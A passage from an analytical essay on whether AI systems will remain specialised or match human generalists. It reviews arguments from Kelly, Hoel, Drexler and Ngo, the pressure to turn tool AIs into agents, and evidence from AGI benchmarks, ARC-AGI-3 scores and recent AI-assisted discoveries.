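Developers may ignore this recommendation, though, so it is not a forecast of what they will build. The proposal also leaves open who or what would coordinate the specialised parts. El-Mhamdi and colleagues say that as specialisation becomes finer, determining who, or what higher-level algorithm, decides each part's speciality becomes a challenge. If an algorithm decides, machines will be doing some of the integration as well as the specialised work.

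### Trade-offs in brains and in machines

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel makes an argument similar to Kevin Kelly's claim that no single mind could do everything as well as specialised ones. Hoel thinks mental abilities mostly trade off against each other, so that better attention, say, might mean worse memory. He points to savants, who excel at one thing and struggle with much else. He therefore expects specialists to outcompete any general intelligence, and he believes artificial neural networks are already outcompeting people in this way: "It's the generalists who are being replaced." If Hoel is right, the advantages of specialisation will hurt human generalists, because specialised machines will take their work first.

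In the blog essay *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, Kaura replies to Kelly and Hoel that most of these trade-offs come from biology. A larger brain needs more energy, produces more heat and has to fit through the birth canal. Neurons in the cortex are already close to the size at which random events in their membranes would make them misfire. Evolution also shaped human minds for life in groups, where being likeable can help more than being right. A computer has none of these constraints, so its designers can give up abilities that only an organism needs. Kaura adds that mental abilities tend to go together in most people, which is the opposite of what the sliders predict. Where two styles of thinking do conflict, a machine might be able to switch one off temporarily.

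Kaura also considers language a slow and vague way for people to combine what they know. A machine whose parts exchanged information directly could do better. Specialised AI is useful as long as people can understand its outputs and put them together, but some problems are too complex for that. Kaura expects someone to build a more general machine for these problems as soon as it is feasible.

The limits on machines that a commenter on the essay mentions also apply to brains, as the no-free-lunch theorem does. Sorting N items takes at least about N log N steps, and there is only so much to learn from a fixed set of noisy data. A limit would keep people ahead only if it restricted computers more than brains. Kelly suggests one such limit, that only a brain can run human-style thought efficiently. Kaura grants that this might be true but argues that a machine could predict and influence the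 world very well without thinking as people do.

### Comprehensive AI services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report by the engineer Eric Drexler for the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, describes in detail how specialised machines might come to do nearly everything. Drexler starts from what AI developers sell, which is mostly services that each perform a limited task, such as translation or image recognition. Earlier studies of superintelligence had usually imagined a single mind pursuing goals.

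Developing a service involves interpreting what the client wants, suggesting a design, asking for clarification, testing the result, monitoring it in use and upgrading it. As AI automates these tasks, developers can produce new services faster, including services that help to develop others. Eventually there would be a service for practically anything people want done, or a quick way to make one. If the city's planner needed a model of how silt builds up in the harbour, she could ask for it, and other services would build it. Drexler calls this comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, his slides for a January 2019 workshop, he described the comprehensiveness of CAIS as filling the role that generality has in AGI.

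In Drexler's model, a machine is specialised if it does a single job, and it may still know a great deal about many fields. His example is translation. The task is only to turn one text into another, but a superb translator might draw on psychology, history, chemistry and engineering.

In Drexler's model, people direct the services. He expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority, because quality matters more than speed in strategic planning, and a system that could make excellent decisions could just as well offer people excellent options. In his slides, he calls the model mostly descriptive and partly prescriptive, so some of this is recommendation rather than forecast.

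This resembles the human-generalist view, with services as the specialists and people above them. But Drexler assumes that advances in AI will let developers automate all human tasks step by step, and he doesn't claim that people will be better at integration. He also observes that some services already provide "the service of aggregating and coordinating other service providers". Services could therefore combine the hydrology, finance, law and politics of the flood plan and present the council with several finished plans. The council would have real power, and its choice might suit the residents better than a machine's choice would, but the services would have done the integration before the council met.

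Richard Ngo accepts part of this picture in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), which he wrote after several months of conversations with Drexler. He is sympathetic to the idea that services will replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. For example, a system might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace them in most cases, without understanding the law as people do.

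Ngo doubts that services could do everything, because many complex tasks don't divide neatly. To write his comments on Drexler's ideas, he had to keep an overall impression of them in mind and revise it as he went, and he doesn't see how several services could share that job. He doesn't object to an AGI made of parts, but he thinks parts with roles people can specify will do worse than parts whose roles the system learns. And if many services turn out to need similar faculties, it would be more efficient to merge them into one system that learns new tasks quickly. Indivisible tasks might help human generalists for a time, since people could do the work that no single service can, but Ngo sees them as a reason to expect developers to build a unified machine.

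If tasks do divide, something has to combine the services for each new purpose. Ngo thinks this takes a broad understanding of the world, and he imagines an "overseer" service trained to do it. People might hold the position at first. But Ngo sees no reason to keep a human chief executive once they can't improve on the strategy one AI recommends or on the way another carries it out. He and Drexler disagree about whether people will hand over authority, but neither bases his case on people being better than AI at combining services.

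### From tools to agents

Ngo's overseer would be an agent AI, which takes actions itself, whereas a tool AI answers questions or proposes plans and leaves the acting to a person. If AI systems stayed tools, people would have to carry results from one to the next, and so would have at least some part in the integration.

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that a world of tool AIs is unstable because people prefer the more capable product. Agents are more competitive economically, and Branwen expects them to be more intelligent too. An agent can choose which data to acquire, how long to spend learning, when to consult a database or run other software, and how to adjust its own design. A system that learns to make these choices well should get better answers than one that leaves them to others.

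*Tools want to become agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion through an argument about plans. Suppose a city asks a tool AI for the best way to build a wall using the city's money, energy and influence. The city also has the AI, which may be its most capable resource, so the post concludes that the best plan will use the AI. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that AI companies are already trying to build agents because their users want them and because it makes business sense.

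These arguments don't show that machines will become generalists, because a machine can act on its own and still be narrow. A chess program, for example, chooses its own moves but can only play chess. The arguments do weaken the idea that people will always be needed to pass work between specialised tools, since Branwen expects agents to learn which tool to use next and what to do with its answer. Most of an agent's knowledge might still come from a large model trained only to make predictions, but the fairly simple program that decided what to ask it would then be doing the planner's job.

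The pressure could also be weaker in some places than in others. A city that fears lawsuits might require a person to approve each step, and a government might ban agents from certain uses. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, model the economy under two scenarios. In one, AI is restricted to tools that assist people. In the other, agents perform tasks at least as well as people do and can replicate themselves.

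### The best performer in each field

Even if general machines become very capable, the best performer in each field might be a specialised one. People with higher general intelligence tend to do better at all sorts of tasks, but nobody is among the world's best at everything. If success in each field were independent, a given person's chance of reaching the top 0.1% in ten fields would be one in 10^30. Abilities are correlated, so the real chance is higher but still tiny. AI systems might also share a design but differ in what they have practised.

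However, developers can raise the general ability of machines by far more than it varies among people. When OpenAI moved from GPT-3 to GPT-4, its model improved at nearly everything at once, whereas an adult usually improves in one or a few fields in a year. A defender could reply that a 20-year-old is better than a ten-year-old at almost everything, yet adults still specialise. That analogy may describe well how machines will differ from one another, but, as with Kelly's trade-offs, we can't infer from it how they will compare with people.

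A general machine could lose to specialised machines in every field and still beat every person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a score in any field is general ability plus practice. The best human hydrologist, lawyer and financier each have 3 points for general ability and 4 for practice in their own field, so each scores 7 there. A general machine with 9 points for general ability and none for practice scores 9 in every field and beats all three. A specialised machine with the same general ability and 4 points for practice scores 13 in its own field and beats the general machine there.

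Even if machines stay specialists, a machine can specialise in integration. A developer might train one system purely to turn reports from hydrologists, lawyers and financiers into plans. If concentrating on one task improves performance, this system should do it better than a person who has to divide her effort among many tasks. The advantages of specialisation therefore give no reason to expect integration to stay hard for machines or be left to people.

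### The record up to 2011

For decades, AI improved mostly one task at a time, so it seemed likely to continue that way. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, by lukeprog (LessWrong, 22 November 2011), collected objections to the idea that machines would rapidly improve themselves. A commenter, Morendil, proposed another: "We have made little progress toward cross-domain intelligence." Morendil wrote that machines were overtaking people in more and more narrow domains, but that carrying insight across domains seemed as elusive as ever and no promising approach was attracting large numbers of researchers.

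This was a fair description of 2011, but weak evidence about the future, because most people who expected broad machines later in the century didn't expect them by 2011. Someone in 1960 might have thought there was a 50% chance that broad machines would never arrive and that, if they did, every year from 1960 to 2160 was equally likely. By 2010, a quarter of that period had passed without one. The chance of seeing none by then was 100% if they were never going to arrive and 75% if they were, so the probability she gave to their never arriving should have risen only from 50% to 57%.

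Morendil's remark about researchers was more informative, since a lack of promising methods is a reason not to expect a breakthrough soon. But methods can change quickly, so the remark was little help in predicting the longer term. Under the same post, DavidPlumpton suggested that the next 50 years might look much like the last 50, with specific kinds of problem-solving working well and nobody knowing how to create AGI. Another commenter, magfrump, listed milestones that would make AGI seem nearer, including understanding questions in ordinary language and fixing bugs automatically, both of which language models now do.

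*State of play of AI progress*, an article from the newsletter Interconnects, describes almost the reverse of Morendil's picture. It contrasts language models with AlphaGo, which became far stronger than any person by training in a single narrow domain. Language models were instead becoming more robust in the areas where they already worked, and developers kept finding a few new areas where they could work very well. The narrowness of machines in 2011 didn't show that they would stay narrow, so we should also be cautious about assuming that their recent spread into new areas will continue until they match people in all of them.

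### Bodies, tacit knowledge and complexity

Other arguments hold that machines lack something human understanding requires. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that "we can know more than we can tell". People ride bicycles, recognise faces and sense that a meeting is going badly without being able to state the rules they follow. According to El-Mhamdi and colleagues, automation has usually meant turning a worker's skill into a procedure, which is hard if the worker can't explain the skill. They add that machine learning reduces the difficulty, because a system can learn a procedure that no one can describe.

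A system still needs something to learn from. The inspector who knows how old brick culverts fail may have crawled through hundreds of them without anyone recording what he saw and felt, and a machine without a body can't easily gather that experience. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, proposed testing whether a machine can make a cup of coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. Goldfeder and colleagues say the test highlights that language alone is not enough for intelligence. A partial reply, from Kaura's essay, is that a machine can get things done in the world without reproducing the way human thought depends on a body.

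But if machines do remain bad at everything that needs a body, the people with a lasting advantage would be the inspector in the culvert and his colleague at the landowner's kitchen table. The planner, who works mostly with documents, would have less protection unless her judgement depends on tacit knowledge of the city and its politics. The argument from bodies therefore supports a future of super-specialists at least as well as one of human generalists.

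LeCun has a more technical objection, aimed at today's language models. These models produce text one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on the ones before it. If each step has a probability e of going wrong and nothing corrects mistakes, the chance of getting n steps right is (1 − e)^n. With e at 1%, a model would get through 100 steps without a mistake about 37% of the time, and through 500 steps less than 1% of the time. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that such models are brittle over long tasks, and preparing a flood plan is a long task.

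The formula assumes that errors are independent and permanent. A person also makes more than one slip in 500 steps, but she checks her work and corrects it, and a machine that did the same could last much longer than the formula predicts. The objection also applies to only one design, and Goldfeder and colleagues don't expect machines in general to fail at long tasks. They favour a design based on world models, which let a system simulate the results of a possible action.

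*Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), by the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith, goes further and argues that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. Human intelligence, they say, is a capability of the brain and body, which together form a complex system. Such a system keeps changing, behaves differently in different contexts and produces new kinds of behaviour, so no fixed set of probabilities describes it. They argue that mathematics can't model such a system accurately enough to reproduce what it does, and that a computer can only run mathematical models. They conclude that no computer can have human-level intelligence, although machines can be very useful wherever patterns are stable. They apply the argument to conversation, because speakers keep changing the subject, their purposes and what their words mean.

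It is plausible that nobody can model a brain, or a city council, well enough to predict what it will do in ten years. But the argument also requires that a machine must model the brain to do what a brain does. Aeroplanes fly without modelling birds, and AlphaGo Zero surpassed human players without learning from their games. Likewise, a machine in conversation has to say something sensible, which it can usually do in many ways, without predicting exactly what a person would say. Language models learned from text written by people, with all their complexity, and now hold conversations on a wide range of subjects.

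Landgrebe and Smith could answer that this is only imitation, and that it will fail when circumstances no longer resemble the training data. This is a serious worry for floods and politics, where the past can be a poor guide. But we would have to test machines to find out, so mathematics alone would no longer settle the question. People can't predict complex systems accurately either, yet they run cities and raise children. If people do this with rough models, experience and frequent correction, Landgrebe and Smith need to show that a computer couldn't use the same method.

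### The case that machines can match people

The simplest reason to think that a machine could match people across domains is that the human brain, a physical system, already has that breadth. It weighs less than a kilogram and a half and uses about as much power as a dim light bulb, yet it can learn both hydrology and law. Unless this ability depends on something outside physics, some arrangement of matter can produce it. Chalmers gives a version of this argument in *The Singularity*, where he says that the brain is a machine and that if engineers emulated it, the result would be AI. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, which suggests that people could produce something similar on purpose.

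The argument shows that breadth is physically possible, but not when anyone will achieve it in a machine or how much that would cost. It also doesn't show that a computer is the right kind of machine. Landgrebe and Smith can agree that the brain is physical and still deny that software could do its work. Answering them requires the further premise that a brain's abilities come from how it processes information, whatever material does the processing.

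Machines also have the advantage that their knowledge lasts longer. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones argued that as knowledge accumulates, each generation of inventors has more to learn. They can study for longer or choose a narrower field, and people with narrower fields have to work in teams. In records of inventors, Jones found that age at first invention, specialisation and team size all increased over time.

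If it takes ten years to master a field, a woman who started at 20 would be 60 by the time she had mastered hydrology, finance, law and politics. She would retire shortly afterwards, and her successor would have to begin again. Software does not have this limit. As Yampolskiy noted, developers can put many abilities into one AI agent and then copy it cheaply as often as they like. In *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, lukeprog lists speed, ease of copying and goal coordination among the advantages machines have simply because they are digital.

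Copying matters because a model that has learned many fields can keep them and pass them all on to its copies. Copying alone doesn't combine fields, since a thousand copies of a hydrology model still cover only hydrology. People get round the limit on what one person can learn by working together, as Jones's inventors did, so much of human breadth already belongs to groups rather than individuals. The planners in a department together know more than any one of them, and Drexler similarly observes that today's superhuman competencies belong to organisations. Networked machines could pool what they have learned in the same way, and much faster.

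Companies also have commercial reasons to build broad systems. El-Mhamdi and colleagues, who regret this, explain that a product becomes more valuable when it connects with others from the same company, which encourages firms such as Microsoft to sell all-in-one packages. They add that a language model lets software developers tackle many problems with a single component. Regulation can also favour broad systems. After lobbying by companies with large models, they say, the European Union's AI Act placed more restrictions on some specialised models than on models presented as having general capabilities.

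Broad products have drawbacks that could put buyers off. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that such products concentrate market power, and that one failure can affect everyone who relies on them. When foreign intruders broke into Microsoft's cloud in 2023, they compromised American institutions and may have put all of the company's customers at risk. A hospital or a city might prefer narrow systems for this reason. But as long as most buyers want breadth, developers will keep trying to provide it, though they may not succeed.

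None of this proves that machines will match people across domains. Even if breadth is physically possible, easy to copy and profitable, machines might still run into an obstacle that nobody has thought of. Morendil warned in the 2011 discussion against assuming that non-biological minds have no constraints just because we can't imagine any. But the human-generalist view depends on the claim that machines will not match people, not just that they might not, and none of the arguments for specialised machines gives good reason to believe this stronger claim.

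## How well do today's AI systems work across domains?

None of the arguments for specialised machines rules out a machine that works across domains. Researchers have tested the breadth and transfer of today's systems in some detail, but they have no standard test for integration across fields. Most of the evidence on integration comes from what machines have and haven't discovered.

### Breadth

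Psychologists have spent more than a century giving people different kinds of mental tests and looking for patterns in the scores. If people who do well on one test also tend to do well on another, the two tests probably draw on a common ability. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which grew out of this work, arranges abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

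*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory to score AI systems. It defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It gives ten broad abilities equal weight, with up to ten points for each. The table shows the paper's scores for two of OpenAI's models, with example tasks.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
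|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem about dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Name someone you met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
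| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Multiply three small numbers quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The total more than doubled in about two and a half years, but the gains were uneven. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics but zero for storing new memories. It also scored zero on the adaptation part of reasoning, which means working out an unstated rule from simple feedback on each guess. Hendrycks and colleagues call this profile "jagged" and conclude that current systems are narrower than well-educated people overall, though far smarter at some specific tasks.

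Developers can work around the missing memory by giving a model a huge amount of text to reread each time, or by letting it search a database. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" because they use a strength in one ability to cover for a weakness in another, which creates a brittle illusion of generality. They say that rereading everything is expensive and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Preparing a flood plan is one such task. In October a planner may remember how a landowner hesitated over a question in March, but a model has that detail only if somebody wrote it down and the model searches for it.

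Critics have objected to adding up the ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that an average can hide a complete lack of ability in one area behind exceptional performance in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that cannot retain new information could be generally intelligent. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. GPT-5's geometric mean would be zero, because one of its scores is zero. But if GPT-5 gained a single point for memory, it would rise to about 49%, so this method exaggerates small changes in very low scores. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that their total can mislead and recommend reporting all ten scores.

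The tests leave out physical skills and use only English. They also cover what most educated people know, not what experts know, so GPT-5 gets no credit for knowing far more hydrology and law than an ordinary graduate. This is a serious omission for the human-generalist view, which compares one planner's knowledge with everything the machine has learned. Full marks require mastering every ability on the list, and many graduates would presumably fall short.

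These scores are also getting old. The 57% is the score of a model from August 2025, and newer models may do better on the same tasks. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still relied on these figures in November 2026, thirteen months after Hendrycks and colleagues published them.

### Do a machine's abilities rise together?

AI systems that score well on one test tend to score well on others, as people do. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, by Ilić and Gignac and by Ren and colleagues, which found that many of AI systems' abilities correlate strongly with the amount of computation used in their initial training.

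Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems) into one Capabilities Index. Its pages *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) give scores of 125.8 for GPT-4, 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. A single number would be a poor summary if models good at programming were usually bad at mathematics.

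Scores may rise together because developers who spend more on training usually give the model more material on every subject, rather than because of a general ability. Correlations also can't reveal an ability that every model lacks, because a test on which every model scores the same correlates with nothing. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, both scored zero for storing memories. So the index is good evidence that models are improving across the subjects it covers, but weak evidence that they lack nothing important.

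Computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, describes failures that an index's average tends to hide. A system that beats people at advanced mathematics sometimes fails a primary-school problem, or answers a question correctly in one wording but struggles with it in another. Strengths can be just as uneven. Todd notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that current systems know more languages than any person.

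People's abilities are uneven too. For example, they are bad at finding the longest route through a set of points. For the planner, it matters where a machine's weak spots are and whether she can predict them. She may know that a colleague is good with numbers but bad with deadlines. A machine that handles a difficult borrowing schedule but misreads a simple date is harder to supervise, because its success at the difficult task gives her little idea of what else to check.

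### Transfer

A model that has read about every field will do well on questions from every field, even if it can apply little of what it learned in one field to another. To test this kind of transfer, researchers need tasks that the model can't have read about.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by François Chollet, designed ARC-AGI-3 for this purpose. It is a collection of simple video games on a 64-by-64 grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper, explains that players get no instructions, so they have to explore, work out what each action does, guess what counts as winning and then plan how to win. The games use no language and require no outside knowledge beyond very basic ideas that the designers assume everyone has. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones into harder puzzles. There are 25 public games, 55 that the foundation uses for its own tests and 55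 that it keeps for competitions.

The foundation tested the games on about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it.

*Schema* (2026), a paper on a system for exploring unknown environments, explains how games are scored. Later levels count for more, with level 1 given a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2 and so on. A completed level scores its weight multiplied by (h/a)², where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the machine took. The multiplier can't exceed 1.15.

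Suppose a game has six levels, with weights that add up to 21, and a machine completes the first four. If it uses as many actions as the baseline, it scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/21, or about 48%. If it uses twice as many, each level counts for a quarter as much and the score falls to about 12%. If it uses half as many, the score is still 48%, because a second rule caps the score at the completed levels' share of the total weight. A machine therefore can't score well by trying everything until something works.

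The foundation says that people can solve all the games, but not every person solves all of them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score about 48%. The average is below 100% because some testers gave up on a level and others finished it slowly.

In March 2026 the best AI system scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) records that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16% by 24 July. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. The three scores are comparable because ARC Prize used its standard set-up for all of them. Shipper's claim that language models handle entirely novel problems badly was reasonable in 2024 and still looked so in spring 2026, but it no longer holds for problems of this kind.

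Astra also has a much better-known score of 99.9%. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and determines what the model can keep from one move to the next. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness used features OpenAI had designed for the model, which preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

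| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra did better at no reasoning effort than at maximum effort without it. Similar features also helped earlier models. OpenAI reported in July that its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the many reports, including The Next Web's own, that compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol got 7.8% on the Standard harness, so the comparison mixes an improvement in the model with a change in the software around it. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

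The higher score may be fairer for comparing a machine with a person, though, because people don't lose their train of thought after every move, and the planner will use whatever software makes the machine work best. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games.

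People were still much cheaper. Astra's best run on the Standard harness cost about $26,000, or roughly $475 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* argues that the games make the same demands as real tasks, which also involve novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation. But the foundation also accepts that its games are tightly bounded. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, and every game has a definite goal. In Epstein's terms, ARC-AGI-3 is like a wicked environment in that players start without the rules, but it gives the quick and reliable feedback of a kind one. A city choosing a flood wall doesn't get such feedback, because it can't test each design in repeated floods.

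### Patel's question

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has pointed out to several guests that language models have memorised nearly all human knowledge but have not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He says a moderately intelligent person who knew so much would notice that two things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure. The blog Marginal Revolution printed his question in *Dwarkesh's Question* (February 2025). The economist Tyler Cowen, who writes the blog, had joked in 2023 that the models probably had made such connections but nobody had asked them for any, though by 2025 he was less sure.

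If machines can hold all the knowledge and still fail to connect it, people have a role that giving machines more knowledge won't take away. Noah Carl, writing in the magazine Aporia, collects some early answers to Patel's question about this failure. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected the problem to go away as models grew. Eric Michaud, then a graduate student at MIT, suggested that training a model to predict the next piece of text may do little to teach it higher forms of thinking. Carl had cited a study in which AI produced 35 of the 40 best ideas for new products and business students produced the other five, but he came to think this missed the point, since Patel was asking about scientific discoveries.

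Gwern's *LLM Daydreaming* gives a more mechanical explanation. A model stops learning when its training ends, so it can't build on its own thoughts. Gwern knows of no person with comparable amnesia who has produced a major new idea. A language model also works only when someone prompts it, while people go on thinking when they have no task. Someone in the bath may connect two distant subjects, perhaps because the brain keeps trying out pairs of memories in the background and brings the few interesting ones to attention.

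Gwern proposes a program that would pick two facts at random, have one model suggest a connection between them, have another judge whether the connection was any good, and store the best results for use in later pairs. A million facts make about 500 billion pairs, nearly all of them useless. Gwern guesses that a system like this might cost users 20 times as much as one without it, which few would pay for an occasional insight. On this account, people are better at making connections because AI systems lack such a program and it would be expensive to run, and developers could change both.

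Patel's comparison may also be too generous to people. Many generations saw maps on which Africa and South America seem to fit together before anyone proposed that the continents had moved. Farmers bred animals selectively for thousands of years before Darwin and Wallace proposed that selection also happens in nature. People who had all the relevant facts usually failed to connect them too. Still, a model has far more facts to connect than any farmer did, so its failure needed more explanation.

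### Discoveries since then

A machine that produces new truths will also produce new falsehoods. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) analyses this problem with the Good–Turing estimate from statistics. If a naturalist has recorded 1,000 animals, 50 of which belong to species she has seen only once, the estimated chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is about 50 in 1,000. Similarly, facts that appear only once in a model's training data indicate how much lies outside the data, where discoveries have to come from.

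Under the assumptions of an earlier theory of why models invent facts, no learning algorithm could discover anything. People do discover things, so those assumptions must be too strict for the real world. The paper therefore adds the assumption that discoveries lie on a fairly small frontier of plausible conjectures, with far more falsehoods beyond it. Even this frontier doesn't fully separate discoveries from fabrications, so someone or something has to check the conjectures.

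Much of the evidence of machine discovery comes from mathematics, where researchers can check results more conclusively than in other sciences. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. It also reports that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of very difficult problems. A high score is strong evidence that a machine can solve problems, but people already know the answers to most of the problems in the collection.

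In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI acknowledged that the other results could contain errors, according to The Next Web. Even proofs that pass in Lean need some human review, because the computer checks that the conclusion follows from the definitions, but not whether the definitions capture what mathematicians meant or whether the result matters. The number of correct and important discoveries may therefore be much smaller than 722. If even a few of the results are both correct and important, Patel's question in its original form is out of date.

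Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, writing earlier in the year in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, are less impressed by mathematical results. They say that some of the many problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind stayed open because hardly anyone had worked on them. They cite the mathematician Terence Tao for the view that machines solved them mainly by searching, recombining and repeating existing techniques very quickly.

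That may be a fair reason to withhold the word "genius", but it does little to support the view that people would remain the generalists. Shipper thinks the role of generalists is to recombine what is already known. If a machine can do that with techniques from mathematics, anyone who holds that view has to explain why it couldn't do the same with knowledge from hydrology and law.

The mathematical results are evidence of integration within one field, but they may not extend to work that joins several. In mathematics, all the pieces are written down in a common language, and everyone accepts the same standard of proof. A flood plan, by contrast, combines a hydrologist's probabilities, a lawyer's precedents and a politician's judgement of what people will accept, and no computer can check whether the three fit together.

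Biology is a little closer to that kind of work, but the best-known recent case is hard to interpret. In September 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic said its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* that a research group in Copenhagen said it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If those findings already contained the main idea, the case shows that Claude can work usefully with expert material. It would answer Patel only if Claude made a connection that the researchers had missed.

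### Choosing a problem and judging the result

A person who gives an AI system a good question has already done part of the thinking. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argues that models are like students who can answer everything, while science needs students who notice and question what everyone else missed. He suggests testing whether a model starts to ask the right questions about a recent discovery it knows nothing about. He admits this is difficult because most models are trained on nearly everything people have written.

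Knowing a field well can make it harder to question. *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026) restricted what a language model knew about a topic, to imitate a newcomer. The restricted models' research proposals regularly scored higher than those of ordinary models for novelty and usefulness, and their ideas became more practical when a well-informed model acted as a mentor. Shipper would recognise the outsider's advantage, but here both the outsider and the expert were machines. The proposals weren't carried out, so we don't know how many would have worked.

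In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

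There were only two cases, and the judges had their own idea of what a good answer looked like. But the agents didn't produce research that specialists would accept, even though people had chosen the questions and the agents could write and run the experiments, which many people would have expected to be the hard part.

OpenAI's figures suggest something similar. In September 2026 the company announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security, a news site, reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. These measurements are OpenAI's own and cover only AI research. An intervention could be anything from a small correction to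 a new plan, so the figure doesn't show how much of the thinking people did.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a more specific weakness in judgement. In a 2025 study, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions, and their final ratings often agreed. When the evidence was thin or mixed, however, people tended to lower their confidence or decline to give a verdict, while the models gave confident verdicts even when the material included warnings about uncertainty. A planner needs to know when a flood model's results are not useful for a particular district. If newer AI systems still have this fault, she will have work to do, though it will be closer to checking than to integration.

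### Has general intelligence already arrived?

Some researchers think that machines have already reached human generality. In a comment in *Nature* in February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues from linguistics, computer science and philosophy argued that current language models are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. According to Johnson's article for the University of California, the four define general intelligence as ability in many domains and strong performance within them. They don't require perfection, mastery of every task or a human way of thinking, since no person could meet the first two standards and the third assumes what is in dispute.

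Chen and colleagues arrange the evidence in three tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation. In a March 2025 test, people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they judged the actual people to be human. The second tier is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems in several fields, and the top tier is revolutionary discovery. Chen and colleagues say the best models have reached the first two tiers, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

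In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects that behaviour alone can't establish intelligence. A table that listed a suitable reply to every possible message could hold any conversation, but nobody would call it intelligent. When we infer intelligence from people's behaviour, we also know that they have brains like ours. This is a strong objection to the claim that machines think, but it matters much less for the planner's job, because a table that produced good flood plans would replace her whether or not it understood them.

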